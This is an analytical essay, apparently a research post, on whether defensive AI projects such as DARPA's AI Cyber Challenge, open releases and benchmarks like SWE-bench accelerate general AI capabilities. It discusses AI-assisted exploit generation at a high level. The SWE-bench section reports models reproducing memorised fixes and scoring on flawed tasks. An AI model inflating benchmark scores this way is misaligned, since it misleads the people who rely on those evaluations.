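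The safety researchers may have sped up AI more by helping to build the models they wanted to study than by developing human feedback. Ngo writes that Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team and now runs Anthropic, justified building GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly by arguing that alignment research needed more capable models. After moving to DeepMind, Irving started work on its first large language model in 2020. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. In 2023 he had already said that the stronger case against safety researchers concerned their part in training language models rather than human feedback itself.

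The benefits came more slowly than Christiano had hoped. He wanted to get simple human feedback working so that researchers could move on to methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a person. He later said that these methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited. Ngo thinks researchers mostly never moved on to these methods. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team working on this kind of supervision, disagreed in a reply, arguing that researchers cannot tell whether debate adds anything until they know how well plain human feedback works.

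Christiano had also defended the early work by arguing that delay would create an overhang of easy improvements that companies would later make all at once. He thought this would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. Ngo objected that safety researchers have used the same argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness of AI, until almost nothing was left to slow progress later. Marks found most of Christiano's other reasons solid but called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect." Another reader defended a narrower version, that each stage of progress takes longer if it starts earlier, when fewer chips are available.

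It is also unclear whether anyone could have predicted the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Christiano's approach to alignment, had praised the team's 2020 paper on summarizing text, mainly because it measured how the method failed when optimized too far. After learning this, Ngo became somewhat more inclined to see the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

### From OpenAI to a small defensive grant

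The OpenAI team had advantages that few defensive projects share. It worked with some of the best language models before outsiders could use them, and colleagues could put its results straight into products. Some members of Christiano's team began doing this themselves, and their work grew into a separate team. A nonprofit that invented the same method would have had to persuade a lab to test it. The $36 spent on labeling was a minor part of the cost, since the later work depended on OpenAI's models, computing power and engineers.

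The subject of the research mattered as much as where it was done. As Marks observed, many of the most visible problems with AI products are alignment problems, so progress on alignment almost inevitably makes the products easier to sell. A tool that patches hospital software or a system that looks for new pathogens in sewage is much less likely to have that effect.

But even Christiano's low estimate of 0.3 percent implies a high targeting multiplier. If, for illustration, 10,000 people were advancing AI between 2017 and 2020, the average person produced 0.01 percent of the progress, and the multiplier would be 30. Christiano was an exceptional researcher with a strong team at a leading lab, so 30 would be far too high for a typical defensive grant. But his example does rule out the assumption that people who aren't trying to advance capabilities always do so less effectively than average.

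The closest equivalent today may be research on judging work that no computer program can check. Ngo suspects that judging such work could be the next big obstacle to more capable AI, and that methods that help train current models may still fail to supervise much stronger ones. A defensive team might need such a method to decide whether an AI system's security report is correct when no automatic test exists, and labs could use the same method to train models for many other jobs. If the hospital team instead asked device engineers to rate proposed patches and used direct preference optimization to adjust an open-weight model, labs would already know the technique and have little reason to want the data.

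## Who gains when a defensive project publishes its work?

Frontier labs usually gain the least from a defensive project's open release, because they may already have something better. Smaller developers can gain more, since a published result may replace research they could barely afford. Attackers can benefit from a tool that works, even if the labs have a better one. Comparing the project's budget with the labs' spending therefore helps show whether the labs gain, but not whether smaller developers or attackers do.

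Suppose the hospital team publishes everything it made with its $2 million, and copying it saves each developer the full $2 million. OpenAI spends that much on research compute in about 42 minutes, if research gets half of its $50 billion. Z.ai would have taken more than three days to spend it at its rate in the year to mid-2025. The release would also give a criminal group with $50,000 a tool it could not have built, a gain that comparing the savings with developers' budgets does not measure.

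A gain at a frontier lab makes a new capability exist sooner, while a gain at a smaller developer that publishes its models mostly lets anyone download the capability and use it without supervision sooner. A defensive project's release can bring forward this public access by weeks without changing when the capability first exists.

### Findings, data, code and weights

How much each group gains depends on what the team publishes. To use a finding about methods, such as "training on device manuals makes a model better at patching pumps," a reader must still collect the manuals and train the model. Such a finding is useful to a developer with engineers and chips but does little for a small criminal group.

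An attacker may be able to use a published finding about a particular flaw immediately. Even the fix gives attackers information. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that a freely downloadable model turned fixes that Mozilla had published, but not yet delivered to Firefox users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

A dataset, such as thousands of flaws paired with correct patches, mainly helps people who train models. Working code helps anyone who can get it to run. Model weights let recipients use a trained model without repeating the training, and adapt it to new purposes. Weights matter most where the original training was a large part of the field's effort, as it can be in biology. A team can't take weights back after publishing them.

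### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best-documented open release of defensive AI tools came from a competition run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. Between 2023 and 2025, teams in the AI Cyber Challenge built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes, and finalists could accept a prize only if they agreed to release their systems (DARPA, 2024).

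Team Atlanta, a group from several universities and Samsung Research, won the $4 million first prize. The security company Trail of Bits came second and received $3 million (Trail of Bits, 2025). NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* reports that the company had already received $2 million as a finalist. Its $5 million total is within the range of a large defensive grant.

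In the proportional model, the whole $29.5 million would bring general capabilities forward by about five hours at 2026 spending levels. The labs also had little to learn from the finalists' systems, because the finalists built them around the labs' own models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for using those models.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by organizers and competitors, describes how the finalists combined language models with older techniques. The main older technique is fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs the software on huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones crash it. Random changes rarely produce a valid PDF or a correctly encoded web address, so a fuzzer may never reach the code that handles them. The teams had language models read the software and write short Python scripts that generated suitable inputs,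 which the fuzzer then varied.

Most teams also used their models and conventional analysis tools to pick out suspicious code, then had AI agents try to write an input that would trigger the suspected flaw. Inputs that failed still went to the fuzzer, which could sometimes modify one that came close so that it caused a crash. In several systems the fuzzer also reported which parts of the software it had reached, and the agents used this to choose their next attempt.

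Once a system found a crash, a model proposed a patch. The system rebuilt the software, ran the crashing input again and usually ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the model tried again using the error messages. Team Atlanta used eight patching agents of different designs. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it expected cheaper ones to do well enough on small, well-defined steps.

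In the August 2025 final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted, and they patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost per success, where a success is a proof of a flaw, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of linked results. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, which at $152 each would be about 2,400 successes. They found only 72 flaws, 54 planted and 18 real, so many successes must have been repeats or several teams' work on the same flaw. Dividing the spending by the number of flaws gives about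 $5,000 per flaw, which is still cheap compared with paying experts for months, but 33 times the advertised figure.

Part of what the teams released was already available. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and the researchers credit language models for most of that improvement. They also conclude that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three, because several rivals crashed partway through. Much of the winners' advantage came from good engineering, which is hard to copy from a repository.

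### Who has used the released systems?

All seven systems are now open source, but that did not make them easy to use. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), who include members of Team Atlanta, found them still "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year after the final. The winning system needed over 20 virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud and depended on a competition environment that no longer existed. Some of the other teams had added versions or guides for running their systems locally.

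Chin and colleagues built a common platform for such systems, moved the winning one onto it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects. They also released the platform, which removed some of the considerable work still needed to turn the original published code into a usable tool.

The other documented users are mostly the teams themselves. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, by March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. DARPA had paid them $830,000 of the $1.4 million it set aside for this work. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to use the teams' tools. Theori, which placed third, had agreements with fewer than five of them, and one of its researchers blamed red tape and a reluctance to adopt new technology.

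The most successful partnership was in health care. Trail of Bits worked with the US Department of Health and Human Services to look for flaws in medical devices, and the company said the project had fixed many of them. But the company had to build an entirely new system, because the competition had used source code, while medical device software usually comes as machine code that people cannot easily read. The hospitals benefited more from what the team had learned than from the code it had published.

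Attackers have no reason to report what they use, so a list of known users will always overrepresent defenders. What an attacker would need is a better guide to who gains. The patching half of these systems is of little use for an attack, and a crash is only a first step toward taking control of a computer. But an attacker can skip the hardest part of the defenders' job, which is writing correct patches. Trail of Bits' patches were correct 79 percent of the time, and two other teams' less than a third of the time. A bad patch may disable a hospital's device, whereas an attacker can discard false leads and needs only one real flaw.

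The same code can also become more useful after its release. Only one finalist used open models it had adapted itself. The rest relied on commercial models, whose providers can refuse a request or close an account. As freely downloadable models improve, users can switch to one and avoid these checks. The risk of publishing such a tool therefore depends partly on models that other developers have not released yet.

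### How followers catch up

A smaller developer can use its own ideas, copy other developers' ideas or train on the output of a stronger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether these methods can make up for having a tenth of a leading lab's computing power. Z.ai and MiniMax are in roughly that position. In 2025, they together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic did.

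Better ideas alone probably won't close the gap. Testing an idea takes computing power, and the richest labs also attract many of the best researchers.

Others can copy an AI advance within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Even a finding published without its method can help followers, because knowing that something is possible encourages them to invest in it and can save them from pursuing dead ends.

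But the largest labs read the same papers. If a published method makes everyone's training 10 percent cheaper, a lab with ten times as much computing power keeps that advantage. A defensive project's method gives a trailing lab more options without necessarily bringing it closer to the leader, and Z.ai's and MiniMax's heavy spending on experiments suggests that they still need to do their own research even when they can copy others' methods.

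Training on a stronger model's output, called distillation, helps followers more clearly. Developers used answers from DeepSeek's R1 to train a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8 percent. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold computing gap severalfold but does not close it. A developer that wants only one narrow skill can save much more computing.

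Many defensive projects produce such output as a by-product. If the hospital team records a frontier model finding and repairing thousands of flaws, and publishes the records so others can check its work, it has also published training data for that skill. The amount need not be enormous, since about four billion tokens are enough to distill R1, according to Epoch AI. The cyber challenge finalists made 1.9 million model queries in the final round, and if the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 3.8 billion. That average is a guess, the organizers received only part of the teams' logs, and a follower would want records from newer models. Still, a funder who looks only at a project's code could overlook its published records, which might matter most to a smaller lab.

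### How far behind are open-weight models?

Much of the evidence about followers comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Researchers usually measure how far these models lag by finding when the best closed model first reached the same score.

| Date of estimate | Field | Open-weight models measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | The most capable | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
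| May 2026 | General | The most capable since January | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The first two estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the daily figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested skills useful for attacking computer systems, and it also notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The longest recent estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's combined score for such skills.

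These figures suggest that cyber skills spread more slowly than general ones, but the difference may depend on the tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 and similar in cyber skills to one from February 2026, which puts it further behind in general skills than in cyber skills. All of these estimates leave out models that the labs have not released, so the true gap to the frontier is larger.

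When the frontier labs already have a capability, the lag roughly limits how much an open release can help followers. If open-weight developers would match the capability in five months anyway, the hospital team's release brings it to them at most about five months sooner, and probably much less, since they would still have to test the release and train on it. That limit doesn't apply to a capability that no lab is working on.

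### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers of open-weight models can also decide not to use everything available to them. Moonshot, which had scaled up the Muon optimizer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. It made the model by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning, and found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training progressed.

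According to Maier's (2026) summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both from the version it planned to release but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared this version with one trained with both included, using an in-house test that gave each model three attempts to exploit each of a set of recently disclosed flaws.

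| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the scores are Moonshot's own. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model kept about five sixths of its improvement over K3, so most of the hacking skill evidently came from learning to program well in general.

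A small defensive project that publishes a set of hacking exercises gives other developers the kind of material Moonshot removed, which made a difference of 9.5 points on this test. That is a noticeable effect for data that might cost a few million dollars. However, withholding the exercises would leave developers with most of the skill, because they would still train on ordinary code. Moonshot's choice also doesn't bind anyone else. DeepSeek's rival model scored higher than the released Kimi on the same test, and anyone who downloads Kimi's weights can train it further.

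Moonshot said it did not want an open release to advance the limits of AI hacking, and argued that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. An outside test fits that claim fairly well. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, even after the cuts, the model matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks, and that neither completed the hardest one. By that measure, Moonshot's restraint did not much change the usual lag of four or five months.

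### The case for openness

Most defenders are also small. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that hospitals and utilities depend on, and few of them can pay for a long search for bugs with a commercial model. A Trail of Bits director told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on such a search and find only minor ones. The released systems cost much less to run.

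Maintainers also need the half of the work that is useless to attackers. The volunteers behind curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written ones overwhelmed them. A free tool that confirms a flaw and proposes a tested patch would save them more time than another tool that only finds flaws. Moonshot similarly argues that releasing weights would let teams examine old code that rarely gets a security review.

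Withholding a capability also delays its spread only for a limited time. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks on its own, only to trusted defenders. By August, Z.ai had released the open-weight model GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having strong abilities of the same kind. Uren (2026) had already concluded in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that nobody could still confine such abilities to well-meaning users. One more published bug-finder therefore adds little to what attackers can get.

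A few months can still be valuable. According to Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software and could start repairing them before attackers had a comparable model. Attackers also don't have to wait for a purchasing committee, whereas Theori's experience suggests that a utility may take longer to adopt a free tool than a rival developer takes to copy it. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 led Lambert to reconsider the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), though he also saw the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that people were making repairs.

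The argument for openness is therefore strongest for tools that repair flaws and weakest for tools that only exploit them. The hospital team could publish its patching software and give manufacturers time to install the fixes before it describes the flaws. If it had also trained a model to break into infusion pumps, publishing the model's weights would do little to protect hospitals and would give attackers a tool they might otherwise wait years for someone to build.

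## Can a small project change what frontier labs work on?

A small project can change what frontier labs work on, and it can redirect more money than it spends by shifting only a tiny part of their budgets. If a $1 million project leads a lab to reassign 0.1 percent of a $10 billion research budget, it redirects $10 million, ten times its own cost. The $2 million hospital grant would redirect as much as it spends if it changed how OpenAI and Anthropic used 26 minutes' worth of their research compute.

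Redirected money has a different effect from new money. ChatGPT's release attracted investment that raised total AI spending, but a lab that moves chips from one project to another spends the same as before. General capabilities arrive sooner only if the new work advances them more than the old work would have. Suppose labs move a share f of the world's research spending, and would have made the same move t years later without the project. If the targeting multiplier is m₀ for the work they give up and m₁ for the work they take up, then

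time saved ≈ (m₁ − m₀) × λ × f × t years.

With λ = 1, moving 0.1 percent of spending from old work to new work a year early doesn't change when capabilities arrive if the two are equally productive. If the old work was average and the new work is three times as productive, capabilities arrive 17.5 hours sooner. If the new work has no general use, they arrive almost nine hours later.

A benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, can change what labs work on by giving them a target to train toward. A demonstration can convince labs that something is possible or valuable, and governments can create programs to draw lab investment into a field.

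### SWE-bench

The best-documented benchmark of this kind began as a university project. In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues tested whether language models could fix real software problems. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from 12 popular Python projects, and kept the accepted changes that resolved a reported problem and altered the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

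For each task, a model gets the problem report and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to write a fix without seeing the tests, and it succeeds only if the new tests pass and the old ones still do. The programmers' fixes averaged 33 lines, so much of the job is finding where to make the change. Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks.

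The test was cheap to build. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), John Yang recalls sketching the idea with Carlos Jimenez on a whiteboard in one day, then spending three or four months making the results reproducible. They used tests that programmers had already written because they couldn't afford new ones. Even if all seven team members had worked full time for four months at $100,000 a year each, their labor would have cost about $230,000.

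Developers mostly ignored SWE-bench at first. According to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, the race to improve scores began when the startup Cognition launched its coding agent, Devin, in March 2024.

OpenAI then made an improved version of SWE-bench as a safety measure. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, treated the ability to complete software tasks without human help as a sign of risky autonomy, and OpenAI worried that faulty tasks would make models look less capable than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 programmers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three checking each one, and that their ratings ruled out 68 percent. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. If each review took half an hour and cost $50, the reviews cost about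 $250,000 in total.

SWE-bench Verified was meant to measure risk, but within a year and a half developers were routinely reporting scores on it when they announced new frontier models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test by other researchers, and scores on that test rose even faster.

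| Date | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | 1.96% (Claude 2) |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench | 20% (best agents) |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (GPT-4o) |
| About August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% (best model) |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% (best model) |
| Over eight months to 2026 | SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% to 80.3% (frontier models) |

Some of this rise came from changes to the test and to the software around the models, rather than from better models. GPT-4o's score rose from 16 to 33.2 percent when OpenAI moved from the original tasks to the verified ones. According to Epoch AI, the software that lets a model search files and run code matters about as much as the model itself. On a 300-task version of the test, GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7 to 28.3 percent depending on that software, much of which came from people outside the labs.

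### Did labs train for the test?

Several developers trained models on the same kind of task. SWE-bench's format suits reinforcement learning because a computer can score each attempt. Jimenez and colleagues had also released 19,000 training examples from 37 other projects. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes how Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder in 20,000 software environments running at once, and notes the model's leading results on SWE-bench Verified. The survey also covers DeepSWE, which was trained on software tasks with verified completion as its only reward.

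American labs disclose less about their training, but OpenAI's staff have described the benchmark's influence. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins called the benchmark one of the field's "North Star" coding benchmarks. Mia Glaese, a research vice president there, said that a benchmark becomes popular when it measures something important and models still do badly on it, which gives people something to improve. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warned that flawed benchmarks can end up "affecting research priorities." These statements are good evidence that benchmarks influence what labs research, but they don't show how much spending shifted as a result.

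Signs that models had seen the answers are weaker evidence, because a model could have learned them without anyone trying to raise its score. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible without such knowledge. But the tasks came from popular public code, which labs collect for training anyway.

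Part of the effort that labs devoted to the test was probably wasted. OpenAI examined 138 of the verified tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them. A model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would therefore score at most 83.6 percent. The best models already scored 80.9 percent, so further gains could easily come from guessing what a badly written test required. OpenAI later estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark.

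### Would labs have worked on coding anyway?

Even without SWE-bench, labs would almost certainly have trained models to write software, because companies pay for code and a computer can check much of it automatically. OpenAI had already published a coding benchmark, HumanEval, in 2021, and Yang mentions a related test, CommitZero, that other researchers released at about the same time as SWE-bench. Developers also ignored SWE-bench for months, which suggests that a published benchmark has little effect until a company wants to sell something related to it.

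A score can rise without labs changing their plans. In Yang's newest test, ProgramBench, models must rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Every frontier model scored zero when the test came out in 2026, and GPT-5.5 solved one task a week later. A week is too short for a lab to have trained a new model for the test.

But Watkins recalled that the field lacked good tests of realistic coding when SWE-bench appeared. The benchmark probably influenced which coding skills labs worked on first, and perhaps brought some of that work forward by a few months. Suppose it led labs to move 1 percent of the world's research spending into such work six months early, and this work advanced general capabilities twice as fast as the average research it replaced. With λ = 1, the gain would be 1.8 days. These numbers are guesses, but they show that a benchmark can be very influential without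 speeding up AI progress by weeks.

Coding could be an exception because labs use coding agents to do AI research. METR estimates that most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace came from AI assistance. Suppose, for simplicity, that coding agents had doubled the whole field's pace overnight. Having them one day sooner would have added a day of progress at the old pace, which takes half a day at the new pace, so later capabilities would arrive 12 hours sooner. That is about seven times the 1.75 hours that the proportional model gives for a $10 million project. A defensive project that publishes a coding benchmark is therefore more likely to speed up AI than one that publishes a test of pathogen detection.

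### Does redirected effort stay in one field?

Training on software problems can improve other skills. In *SWE-RL* (2025), researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on public records of programmers' software fixes, rewarding it when its own fix resembled the real one. Although the reinforcement learning used only this task, the model also improved on five other tests, including mathematics and general language understanding. A version trained with supervised learning instead got worse on some other tasks.

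This result conflicts with the view, reported secondhand in the 2026 exchange over alignment-relevant skills, that training on one kind of task usually helps little with very different ones. The training may have helped more broadly here because the model learned to put more effort into reasoning before it answered, which helps with almost any hard problem. Current frontier models already do this, so the same training would probably help them less in other fields. Still, reinforcement learning on a defensive task may improve a model's general ability more than the subject of the task suggests.

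### Demonstrations that changed lab priorities

Anthropic gave outside results as one of its reasons for starting work on defensive security. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, October 2025) explains why the company assigned a small team to make Claude better at finding and patching flaws. It cites DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge first, then other labs' discoveries and criminals' use of Claude, including for a large extortion scheme.

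The competition was probably not the deciding cause of the redirection. Its final took place in August 2025, and Anthropic had released the resulting model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by early October, so the team had probably started before the final results came out. Anthropic had also donated model credits to the competition, which suggests it was already interested in the subject. The redirected work may have cost less than the competition's $29.5 million in prizes, since a small team working for a few months probably costs less than that. Redirected spending would be larger relative to the prizes if the same evidence led Anthropic to keep investing in later models.

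The team's effect on Claude is also hard to isolate. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent of the problems in Cybench, a collection of security competition exercises, when given ten attempts at each, compared with 35.9 percent for the model Anthropic had released in February. But Anthropic did not compare Sonnet 4.5 with a version trained without the team's work, and it acknowledged that Claude's security skills had previously improved as a by-product of general progress. The team avoided training that clearly favored attackers, such as writing malware, but competition exercises like these often require exploiting a flaw as well as finding it, so a higher score is not purely a defensive gain.

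Google provides a smaller but clearer example. In 2024, Team Atlanta's system found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, during an earlier round of the same competition. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team for finding security flaws, wrote that the discovery "inspired us" to test Big Sleep, an AI agent it was developing with DeepMind, on SQLite. Google gave the agent recent changes to the program and asked it to look for related mistakes. It found a more serious flaw that attackers could probably have exploited, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google could not find the flaw again with 150 processor-hours of ordinary fuzzing.

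Google had started the project before Team Atlanta's discovery, so the discovery changed only what the agent examined. This change had an obvious defensive benefit, but it had almost no effect on general capabilities because Google used an existing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. A demonstration would affect capabilities more if it persuaded a lab to train a new model.

### AI Forge

The US government is trying to change what frontier labs work on. In 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, joined with CAISI to announce a program called AI Forge. University teams will work on security problems that companies neglect because solving them brings no immediate profit. NSF planned to launch a forum in summer 2026 through which universities, companies and agencies would choose and fund projects.

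DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for these teams, describes the aim as creating "viable pathways for frontier AI companies to invest in these research directions." The idea is that public money pays for the early, risky research, which then gives companies more reason to continue it. DARPA also expects the focus on security and reliability to influence what the wider AI community develops. Eight frontier companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose the research problems at a workshop in January 2026.

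This is clear evidence of an intention to redirect labs, but not evidence that any lab has moved money. NSF describes faster adoption by industry as a hypothesis. Because the companies help choose the problems, they are more likely to use the results, but it is also harder to tell whether they would have done the work anyway. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic was already publishing research on interpretability, one of the program's three areas. Companies could redirect resources before the research produces any results if they supply computing power to the university teams, which the plan for access to "frontier-scale compute" might require.

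The 15 research problems also differ in how much solving them would advance general capabilities. One is to build secure containers that limit what an AI agent can do, and another is to record where a system's code and data came from. Solving these could make AI easier to deploy but would do little to make models more capable. A third is to protect continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while people use it. DARPA considers the benefits of continual learning greater than its risks, and solving the security problem would remove a reason not to use it. The most general of the 15 is to find reliable ways to judge the work of AI systems that do scientific research, including AI research, when no simple test exists. Labs could also use these methods to train better models. A program can therefore move labs toward security research and still speed up progress in general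 capabilities.

### From one defensive task to many

A lab might also copy a defensive project's technique without adopting its purpose. A participant in the 2026 exchange worried that researchers would develop a way to bring out one narrow skill, and that labs would see it work and use it to bring out many others. The participant's example was the prompt "Let's think step by step," though the evidence that it led to reasoning models is weak.

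SWE-bench is a better example of how an approach can spread. It collected problems that people had already solved and used existing tests to score new solutions. Others have since developed coding benchmarks for security, scientific computing and making programs faster, and later versions of SWE-bench cover nine programming languages. Once labs know that a kind of training works on one set of problems with automatic tests, they have a reason to try it on the others.

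The commenter who gave the Ainu example replied that much useful work involves no new technique. Besides collecting data in a neglected field, a team could write the tasks and grading instructions needed to apply a known training method there. Labs would learn little they could use elsewhere from the team's success. Even a new method may not spread if labs already have something better. A way to train models on experts' opinions of philosophical arguments would add little to mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, but it could be more valuable in other fields without such checks. The participant who raised the worry offered to reconsider if people could show that a method with no wider use improves narrow skills.

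Defensive funders can also try to steer labs toward protective work. Forethought recommends creating benchmarks for protective applications because developers treat benchmarks as targets and can use them for automated training. It suggests that a prize for better benchmarks might achieve more than collecting data directly. It also proposes persuading lab leaders to reserve computing power for protective work, which will matter more as AI does a larger share of research. Anthropic invited this kind of influence in 2025, when it said it wanted to see and use more tests of defensive skills.

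Without such tests, labs may favor the skills that are easiest to measure. Glaese attributed much of SWE-bench Verified's popularity to how easily a computer can score it. In security, a crash quickly proves that a program has a flaw, but checking a patch means confirming that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. When Anthropic studied patching in 2025, it had Claude compare each patch with a human-written one. Claude judged only 15 percent to be equivalent, but this method can reject good patches that fix the flaw differently.

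The hospital team could help by publishing a test that automatically checks patches for medical devices. A lab that trained for it would probably be moving effort from another kind of programming, so general capabilities would advance about as much as they would have anyway, while hospitals could benefit a lot. The team would have to keep some tasks private, because otherwise models could learn the published answers and score higher without getting better at patching.

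## Can a project help defense greatly and still add little to capabilities?

A project can help defense greatly and still add little to capabilities if it supplies something that defenders lack and labs have little use for, such as repair records for one brand of infusion pump. This is harder if the project works by making a model reason better in general, because the labs want the same improvement. If the labs spend so much that a project's effect on general capabilities is negligible, its effect on defense may be negligible too.

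### Are the funder's claims consistent?

The critic in the 2026 exchange over alignment-relevant skills doubted that anyone could claim without contradiction that the work is very tractable, that it overlaps with capabilities research, and that companies have already found the easy improvements in capabilities. If the skills overlap, an easy gain in one should be an easy gain in the other, and companies have supposedly already found the easy capabilities gains. The critic thought the overlap was large because the same weaknesses hold back both alignment and AI research. Current models handle loosely defined conceptual questions badly, and they are unreliable when nobody can check the answer.

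The claims conflict only if enough of the gain carries over. Suppose a project raises a defensive skill by d points on a test, and a fraction r of that gain also appears on a comparable test of general skills. If no cheap project can raise the general score by more than ε points, then

r × d ≤ ε.

With d = 40 and ε = 0.5, r can be at most 1.25 percent. A funder who expects a 40-point gain and thinks a quarter of it will carry over is predicting a 10-point gain in general capabilities for $2 million, which is inconsistent with claiming that the easy gains are gone.

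It is tempting to estimate r from how much two skills have in common, but that can be badly wrong. Suppose a model's skill at patching infusion pumps is the sum of its general programming ability, G, and its knowledge of pumps, K:

patching skill = G + K.

Even if G makes up 90 percent of the total, a project that adds only to K leaves programming ability unchanged, so r is zero. Patching still overlaps heavily with programming, K is easy to raise because hardly anybody has tried, and the easy gains in G are gone, so all of the funder's claims are true at once. Real skills don't add up this neatly, but the example shows that a project's effect on capabilities depends on whether the improvement itself is useful elsewhere.

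The commenter who wrote the longest reply to the critic relied on the same distinction, accepting all the claims but denying that they conflict. One example was teaching a model Ainu, and another came from the commenter's own work on a set of decision theory questions. Older Claude models sometimes reasoned as if zero were greater than one when they discussed decision theory, although the commenter did not remember such errors elsewhere. This was possibly because their training had never required careful arithmetic in a text about that subject. If so, a few examples might be enough to make a model apply arithmetic it could already do, without improving its arithmetic in general.

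The commenter preferred collecting data of this kind to inventing general training methods, mainly because someone else, or a future AI system, would probably invent the methods anyway. For example, philosophers could wear microphones to record their discussions, and device engineers could do the same while diagnosing a faulty pump.

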